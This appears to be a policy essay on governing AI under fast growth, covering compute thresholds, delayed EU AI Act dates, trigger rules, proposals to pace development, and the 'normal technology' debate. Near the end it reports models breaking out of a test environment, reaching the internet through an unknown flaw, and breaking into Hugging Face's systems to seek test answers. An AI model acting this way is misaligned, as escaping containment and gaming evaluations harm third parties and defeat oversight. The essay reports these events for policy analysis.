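At 5× a year, frontier training compute takes about 17 months to grow from the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Biden's executive order. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, had passed the EU threshold nine months before legislators agreed on it. No known model had reached the US threshold when Biden signed the order.

| Growth in training compute | Time to grow tenfold |
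|---|---|
| 6× a year | 15 months |
| 5× a year | 17 months |
| 4× a year | 20 months |
| 3.6× a year (training runs stop getting longer) | 22 months |
| 2.5× a year (the growth rate of chip sales) | 30 months |

Raising a compute threshold adds little time before training runs reach it, because the added time grows only with the logarithm of the increase. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 5× a year, they would reach a threshold 100 times today's largest run in 34 months, and one 1,000 times as large in 52.

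In May 2024, Heim and Koessler described models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as at the frontier and models trained with 10^26 to 10^27 as above it. Fourteen months later, Grok 4 was in the higher range. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a threshold above the frontier applies to models whose abilities are hard to predict. With a threshold at the frontier, some models may already be dangerous, while a threshold below it is the most cautious choice but may burden developers unnecessarily. The 10^26 threshold in American law has not changed, but in about two years it has gone from above the frontier to below it.

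### Counts of covered models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates from past releases to estimate how many public models will exceed each compute threshold.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 | 1.6× |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 | 2.7× |

These counts grow more slowly than training compute because each model counts once, however far it exceeds the threshold. In July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number above 10^26 at "only a handful", and reported that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Steady growth from 2 models to 81 would give about 7 in July 2026 and 30 at the end of 2027. The two sets of figures agree, but this is weak confirmation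 because both may come from similar extrapolations. Outside counts probably miss models whose developers keep their training compute secret.

On the median forecast, the number of models above the EU threshold rises more than fivefold in under four years. Some will never go on sale in Europe and others will go out of use, but the EU's AI Office will need to supervise the rest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The American revenue test limits the workload differently, because a company with five models above 10^26 FLOP needs only one risk plan. The number of plans therefore grows with the number of large companies.

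### Where compute misjudges risk

A fixed threshold becomes outdated both because algorithms become more efficient and because training runs grow. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year. A model that needed 10^25 FLOP to train in December 2023 would need only 3.7 × 10^23 three years later, so a developer could match its abilities while staying far below the threshold. Over the same period, the largest runs would grow 125-fold, and 10^25 FLOP would become an ordinary amount.

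The right correction depends on the purpose of the law. After three years, legislators would have had to lower the threshold from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering models of the same ability, but raise it to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP to keep covering only models as close to the frontier as before. These two thresholds differ by a factor of about 3,400. If efficiency gains depend on scale, the lower threshold falls more slowly, but the two corrections still go in opposite directions.

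DeepSeek-V3 is a strong model that falls below the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. It scored higher than the original GPT-4 on standard tests, although GPT-4 took about six times as much compute to train. The law firm Pinsent Masons discussed in 2025 how DeepSeek's efficiency affects the EU test.

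Distillation makes the problem worse, because a distilled model needs little training compute of its own. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature first passed it, also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, one twenty-eighth of the main threshold. The final version leaves distilled models out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

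The gap matters most for a dangerous ability that first appears in a very large model. Suppose one appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Other developers could reach the same ability with less than 10^26 FLOP once efficiency had improved 50-fold. That would take about three and a half years at 3× a year, but only 17 months at 16× a year, Scher's median estimate for developers who are catching up. After that, a company could build a model with the ability and have no obligations under the three state laws.

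Compute thresholds also miss some of the compute used after training. The state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, which covers part of the extra compute behind reasoning models, but they do not count inference. An operator can therefore get better results by letting a model work longer on each problem, or by running thousands of copies together, without changing the model's legal status.

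*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) goes further and calls the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order arbitrary. It argues that efficient training methods let models gain ability without a matching increase in compute, so policies that rely only on FLOP may fail to control the spread of risky models. The complaint about arbitrariness is weaker, since any single number would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Compute as a first filter

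Developers know how much compute they plan to use before they start training. According to the AI Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), cited by Pinsent Masons, training takes so much planning that a developer can tell in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, so a rule that has to apply during training needs a trigger like planned compute.

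Compute is also a single number that a developer can read from its own records. Test results, by contrast, depend on which tasks the tester picks and how hard the tester works to draw out the model's full abilities. A developer may have reason to try less hard if a high score brings extra duties. Outsiders can check a FLOP count only roughly, but a regulator can demand the records.

Heim and Koessler also consider measuring risk with capability tests, risk estimates and effective compute. But estimates of efficiency growth vary so widely that two experts could disagree about a model's effective compute by a factor of 30 after one year, which would make an effective-compute threshold hard for a court to apply.

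Defenders of compute thresholds therefore present them as a way to choose which models to examine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes compute as most useful as an initial metric for identifying models for further oversight and evaluation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that legislation is already at least a year behind AI, but he still proposes a compute threshold to decide which models outside experts must test.

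This defence works better for false alarms than for misses. A false alarm makes the developer pay for an unnecessary evaluation, whereas a dangerous model that the filter misses may not be evaluated at all. In the EU, the Commission can correct such misses by designating a model below the threshold. California only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models, and a company that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP has no duties under SB 53. The filter is therefore a reasonable way to find the first model with a new ability, but it works poorly for cheaper models that later gain the same ability.

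### Provisions for revising the numbers

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, as technology evolves. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that to six. Training compute growing 5× a year would increase about 2.2-fold in six months, which is manageable. But the copy of the provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu still listed the threshold as 10^25 in September 2026. At 5× a year, frontier training compute would by then have grown more than 80-fold since legislators chose that number.

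California has a slower procedure. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. Only the legislature can change them. If it acted on the first report during 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, more than two years after SB 53 became law. At 5× a year, training compute would grow 37-fold in that time. New York's first report with recommended updates is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The New York office that runs the scheme can add reporting requirements by regulation, but the amended act gives it no explicit power to change the 10^26 threshold.

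SB 53 also requires the department to try to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which points to a higher threshold as training runs grow. According to the law's findings, however, models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and more legislation may then be necessary.

A threshold relative to the frontier, such as a tenth of the largest known training run, would rise automatically as training runs grew. It would have been 2 × 10^24 FLOP after GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 after Grok 4. However, each developer's duties would depend on its rivals' training runs, which are often secret, and a new record could suddenly exempt a developer from the law. SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, and a relative threshold does badly on both criteria.

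Tests in dollars are simpler. New York's first version of the RAISE Act required a frontier model to have used more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. At the same $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the FLOP test would have been stricter at first. If chips kept getting 1.49× more cost-effective each year and cloud prices followed, the dollar test would have become the stricter one within a year. The amount of computing it allowed would then have grown by about half every year, far less than 5×. A dollar test can also become stricter when prices rise, as in 2026, when the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30%.

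The amended act replaced the cost tests with California's revenue test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Revenue is easy to audit, but the test uses the previous year's figure. A developer whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2026 to $1 billion in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until January 2028, and a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would never face them.

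Crowell & Moring reports that a Trump administration executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for frontier models specifies no compute threshold and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. An official can change the threshold much faster than a legislature can, but companies are less certain which models the scheme will cover.

### The EU's postponed dates

Fixed dates have proved harder to keep than compute thresholds. Most of the AI Act concerns uses of AI rather than the size of models. Its strictest rules short of outright bans apply to "high-risk" systems, for example in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, postponed these rules.

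| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

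The European Union says it delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The rules therefore slipped because institutions missed their own deadlines, not because AI had outgrown the rules. Developers could tell whether a model exceeded the compute threshold without a technical standard, and the EU kept to the date for the rules that depend on that threshold.

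The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*, called the postponement inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the August date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time, because the Act still overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

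Legislators did respond to one new development by amending the 2024 text to add a specific ban on "nudification" apps, which generate fake sexual images of real people.

Training compute is a poor measure of how much the delay matters, because the high-risk rules depend on how people use AI. Task length is a somewhat better measure. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 4.3 months, the length of benchmark tasks that AI can complete will grow 13-fold during the extra 16 months before the rules on hiring and credit apply. Systems in actual use will probably change more slowly.

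A high-risk system that goes on sale before the rules apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, so systems that enter the market during the extra 16 months can stay exempt even after the rules take effect. That exemption may not last long for AI products that developers update often. Systems for public authorities face separate requirements.

Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027 unless legislators pass another amendment.

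## Proposals for making policy under compounding change

The EU wrote rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT had a mass market. The British scholar David Collingridge described this kind of problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

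Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, added in a 2011 work on the pacing problem that legislatures, agencies and courts were also slowing down. In terms of the lead-time factor, 2^(L/D), Downes argued that the doubling time D is short, and Marchant that the lead time L is also growing.

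Fast growth leaves little time between Collingridge's two stages. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.3 months, and officials first take an ability seriously when it reaches a tenth of the level at which it does harm, they have about 14 months to respond.

### A trigger rule

An agency can use the lead-time factor to decide when to start. Suppose it tracks an indicator of some danger, such as the length of hacking task that AI can complete, and has a view of the level at which serious harm becomes likely. It must start work when the indicator reaches

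2^(−L/D)

of the danger level. If the response takes 24 months and the indicator doubles every 4.3 months, there will be 5.6 doublings before the response takes effect, so the agency has to start at 1/48 of the danger level. If the indicator doubles every 7 months, there will be 3.4 doublings, and the agency can wait until 1/11.

The table gives the starting point for three of METR's doubling times: its original trend, the trend since 2023 on revised tasks, and its figure from November 2026.

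| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/1.8 | 1/2.6 | 1/3.2 |
| 12 months | 1/3.3 | 1/7 | 1/10 |
| 24 months | 1/11 | 1/48 | 1/100 |
| 36 months | 1/35 | 1/330 | 1/1,000 |

Suppose legislators need 24 months to put a rule in force, and they want it in force before AI can complete software tasks that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.3 months, they should have started when it reached 3.3 hours, which Claude Opus 4.5 had passed by November 2025. If it doubles every 7 months, they should have started at 15 hours, and GPT-6 Astra is already at about 40. Going from 40 to 160 hours takes two doublings, or 9 to 14 months, so a response that started now would be 10 to 15 months late.

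The danger level is a guess, but if the true level is twice as high, the deadline moves by only one doubling, about four months. As in a forecast, a mistake about the doubling time matters more. An agency that expects a doubling time of 7 months will start work on its rule when the indicator is at 1/11 of the danger level. If the true doubling time is 4.3 months, the indicator will reach the danger level in under 15 months, and the rule will arrive nine months late, when the indicator is 4.4 times the danger level. An agency that expects 4.3 months when the true figure is 7 will have its rule ready 15 months early.

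### The price of waiting for better data

The choice between those mistakes depends on how much harm each would do. If the two growth rates are equally likely, starting early is better whenever a month of unprotected danger does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a month of unnecessary regulation. If the chance of fast growth is only one in five, the ratio has to exceed 6.5. This comparison understates the case for starting early, because harm probably grows as the indicator climbs, but the case is weaker if a premature rule does damage that outlasts the 15 months.

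Waiting to see which growth rate is right would use up nearly half of the agency's 24 months. A single METR measurement is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and trends with doubling times of 4.3 and 7 months take about 11 months to differ by a factor of two. If growth turns out to be fast, the indicator will have risen sixfold in that time.

Shortening the lead time helps more than improving the forecast. With a six-month lead time, the starting points for the two growth rates are close together, at 1/2.6 and 1/1.8, and an agency that wrongly expected slow growth would be about two months late instead of nine. Much of the lead time is taken up by work an agency could do in advance, such as hiring experts, designing tests and securing legal powers.

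*Radical Optionality*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, recommends building institutional capacity now to keep several responses available. It argues that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, and that governments will have to oversee them to some degree. Officials might, however, use standing powers for other ends. Amodei acknowledges this danger in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and would limit the power to block models to four named risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

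### Disclosure first, binding rules later

Amodei's essay also explains why Anthropic first supported disclosure laws and later called for binding ones. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might misbehave on its own, but it didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. It feared that a detailed law would impose pointless duties and miss the main dangers. Amodei reports that this has happened several times with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He writes that minor requirements on a rigid list can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list.

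Anthropic therefore backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting the information they produced to show where stricter rules should apply. Amodei thinks it is now time for stricter rules, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model whose hacking abilities showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He wants outside experts to test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

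The problem with this sequence is that clear evidence comes late. If lawmakers wait until a risk is undeniable, the indicator is already near the danger level and they still need the full lead time to act. Amodei replies that nothing stronger could have passed earlier, because most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app. That is plausible, but the disclosure laws shortened the later lead time only a little, since none of them created the testing bodies he now proposes.

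Disclosure also works only if companies report the right things. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* doubts that a law could define risk reports in a way that is hard for a reluctant company to game. It notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy of its own. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds important gaps in Europe's duty to report serious incidents, and finds that American state laws may also be poorly equipped for incidents that begin during a company's own tests.

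### The case against legislating for predicted systems

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks governments should wait longer before acting than Amodei recommends. In the 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *How I Approach AI Policy*, he expected systems far beyond the language models of the time to appear between 2029 and 2035, though with much uncertainty. He was willing to let that forecast guide some personal decisions, but wanted much more confidence before recommending laws that would affect millions of people, because early rules are hard to undo and lock in the assumptions of whoever wrote them.

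His example is SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Ball suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cyber risks, but he opposed the bill because he wasn't sure enough about the timing or nature of the threat. He considered the bill's compute thresholds outdated even before the veto. He also said publicly that he would change his mind if models could reflect, catch their own mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI's o1 convinced him that they could, and a year later he supported SB 53.

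The best objection, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that inaction is also hard to undo. Ball himself predicted that AI politics would become coarser and more populist. The reader argues that by the time lawmakers know which policies are wise, they may be unable to pass them.

Ball's own trigger shows the drawback of waiting. Almost 16 months passed between o1's release in September 2024 and SB 53 taking effect, long enough for task length to grow about 12-fold at a doubling time of 4.3 months. The resulting law mostly requires disclosure. Ball had also forecast that AI-assisted hacking would be an unmistakable problem by the end of 2026 and that government would do very little about it. Both predictions look about right so far, so this forecast would have been a good basis for legislation, although Ball considered it too uncertain for that.

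Ball replies that governments can do a great deal without relying on a forecast. He defends "no regrets" measures, which are worth taking whether or not more powerful systems arrive, and wants policymakers to lay foundations for the institutions those systems would require. In practice, this is close to what *Radical Optionality* proposes. The remaining disagreement is over legal powers that would be useful only if the forecast came true.

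### Capability triggers, expiry dates and licensed testers

A rule can avoid forecasts by tying each duty to a measured ability. A company can promise, or a law can require, a particular safeguard once tests show that a model can do a particular thing. If progress slows, the duty doesn't apply. In his November essay, Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and could block the training or use of a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei doesn't propose specific values for the thresholds.

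Stock exchanges already use preset triggers. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, new rules made exchanges halt trading automatically after a sharp fall. This works because an exchange can stop trading at once. A company can withhold an AI model almost as quickly, so a trigger for withholding can be set close to the danger level. Safeguards that take two years to build, such as better security against theft of a model's weights, need a trigger at about 1/48 of that level.

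Measurement is the weak point. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress. A regulator relying on that result could have been more than a year wrong about when the model's successors would reach a capability threshold. It could act on the top of the interval instead, but would then raise more false alarms.

Legislators can also write a law that ends on a fixed date unless they renew it. If task length doubles every 4.3 months, they would have to renew a rule every 14 months to revisit it after each tenfold increase. Few legislatures could keep that up, and a missed renewal leaves no rule at all. The US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025 during a deadlock in Congress, and lawmakers took about six weeks to revive it. A duty to review, like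 those already attached to the compute thresholds, avoids such gaps but lets an outdated rule continue. An expiry date is better only where an outdated rule would do more harm than a temporary lapse.

Delegating testing shortens the lead time further. Under Amodei's June proposal, a government agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration could test AI models, or private organisations could do so under government authorisation and inspection. Testers could then replace an obsolete test without a new act of Congress.

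David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls an earlier version of this idea a "DMV for AI", after the American driver licensing offices known for their queues. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead. Amodei's own essay partly supports this objection. He writes that drug regulators take seven to eight years to process a new medicine and that AI would overload them with drug candidates.

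Several private testers working in parallel could keep the queue short, as long as their number grew. If forecasts are right, about 50 new models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will appear in 2028, or one a week. Testers also need access. thezvi welcomes the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, but says the companies have not fully kept these promises, partly to protect their intellectual property.

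### Slowing development

Those proposals all try to shorten the lead time or start it sooner. The alternative is to lengthen the doubling time. If task length doubled every 8.6 months instead of every 4.3, a response that takes 24 months could start when task length reached 1/7 of the danger level instead of 1/48.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

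The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it, which helps explain how people with different views could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing development.

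Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further in September. It called for slower progress now because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a group of OpenAI's models had attacked another company's systems during a test. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

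On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law's most specific provision would bar a company, for 60 to 90 days after it trains a much more capable model, from using that model to develop its successors, except for safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

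Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. If the same relation held for longer waits, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about six months, and a delay of a full year would take a wait of about half a year.

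Those figures fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, though they come from one model with contested assumptions. Still, task length doubles in about 126 days. An agency with a 24-month lead time that gained those four months could wait to start until task length reached about 1/25 of the danger level, instead of 1/48.

Other critics want to stop rather than slow down. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's proposal amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85, when the driver should stop (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams (2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

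Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step that Anthropic may lengthen. He rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because people would lose its benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares the decision to that of a heart patient considering surgery. The operation might kill the patient and a better surgeon may become available later, but the risk of a fatal heart attack accumulates in the meantime. On this view, a delay is worthwhile only while safety is improving quickly.

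Sacks makes the opposite complaint, that the November plan is "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that testing and reporting are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but businesses that adapt many small models for their own use cannot.

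Some supporters of regulation share part of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises President Trump for opposing regulation and warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

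Amodei's plan would apply only to frontier companies, which answers much of Sacks's point about cost. It would also leave states free to pass stricter laws and keep AI companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. A company seeking protection from competitors would gain little from either provision. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Legislators can't fully address both concerns, because exempting small models to save costs means nobody has to test them.

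Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) question whether the abilities of models determine when society has to act, as proposals for both a quick response and a slowdown assume. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve very quickly while the effects on society unfold over decades.

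Their main historical example is electricity. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganise work and train people differently. Caution also slows adoption where mistakes are costly. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each round of road testing had to be safe before a larger one could begin.

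Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that counts of users exaggerate adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. They think benchmarks exaggerate usefulness too, as does Naam, whose figures imply that performance on real tasks lags performance on benchmarks by almost two years.

If they are right, an agency should apply the trigger rule to adoption instead of ability. Suppose the use of AI in some risky activity doubles every two years. A 24-month response could then start when use reached half the danger level. The harm would already be easy to see by then, so Collingridge's dilemma would be much milder.

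Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, along with better evidence about what AI is doing. They think drastic controls aimed at superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI is a normal technology, because its likely harms, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies. They don't oppose regulation of high-stakes uses. A review in the law journal Jotwell adds that their argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

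### Adoption in 2026

Surveys from 2026 mostly support their account of adoption. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, and use is rising gradually. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it every day. In a McKinsey survey published in August, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. METR's figures imply that task length was growing roughly tenfold a year over the same period.

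However, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, which is hard to explain if its customers' use grew only gradually. The surveys and the revenue growth are consistent if a minority of users, many of them in software, are using AI far more heavily. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to the same Census figures. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that intensity of use matters as much as the number of users, and by that measure AI's diffusion in 2026 looks much less slow than the surveys suggest.

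Planners concerned with jobs or productivity across the economy have good reason to expect effects to arrive over years, but those concerned with software development can't rely on the same delay.

### Harm without wide adoption

Cyberattacks are the hardest case for the theory, because one capable attacker can do great damage even if hardly anyone else uses the technology. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to The Decoder, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach a machine with internet access. They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a possible source of the test answers and broke into its systems.

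This incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. OpenAI was still testing the models, so tracking adoption would not have given any warning. Tracking adoption would also fail to warn of AI that automates AI research, because only a few companies need to adopt it.

The incident also offers some evidence for resilience. Amodei concedes that it hurt no one and did very little economic damage. AI can help defenders too, and Anthropic says it recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects so far look normal but believes that cyber and biological risks justify government limits on what companies can release. They set out the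 costs of such limits and propose ways to improve resilience without them.

One rebuttal, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. It supports a similar policy for the opposite reason, arguing that because AI is abnormal, it would be dangerous for countries to slow their own defences while their adversaries get better at attacking. Resilience is one of the least controversial proposals because these two very different views of AI both favour stronger defences.

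Resilience may not be enough for every risk. Amodei argues that severe biological threats could be harder to manage than cyber threats, because biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory implies that defences spread only as fast as organisations adopt them. An attack needs only one group to adopt a new tool, while a defence may need thousands of hospitals, utilities and small firms to replace old software. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. If a hospital takes two years to replace its systems and attackers' abilities double every 4.3 months, it has to start when those abilities are at 1/48 of the level that would defeat its old systems.
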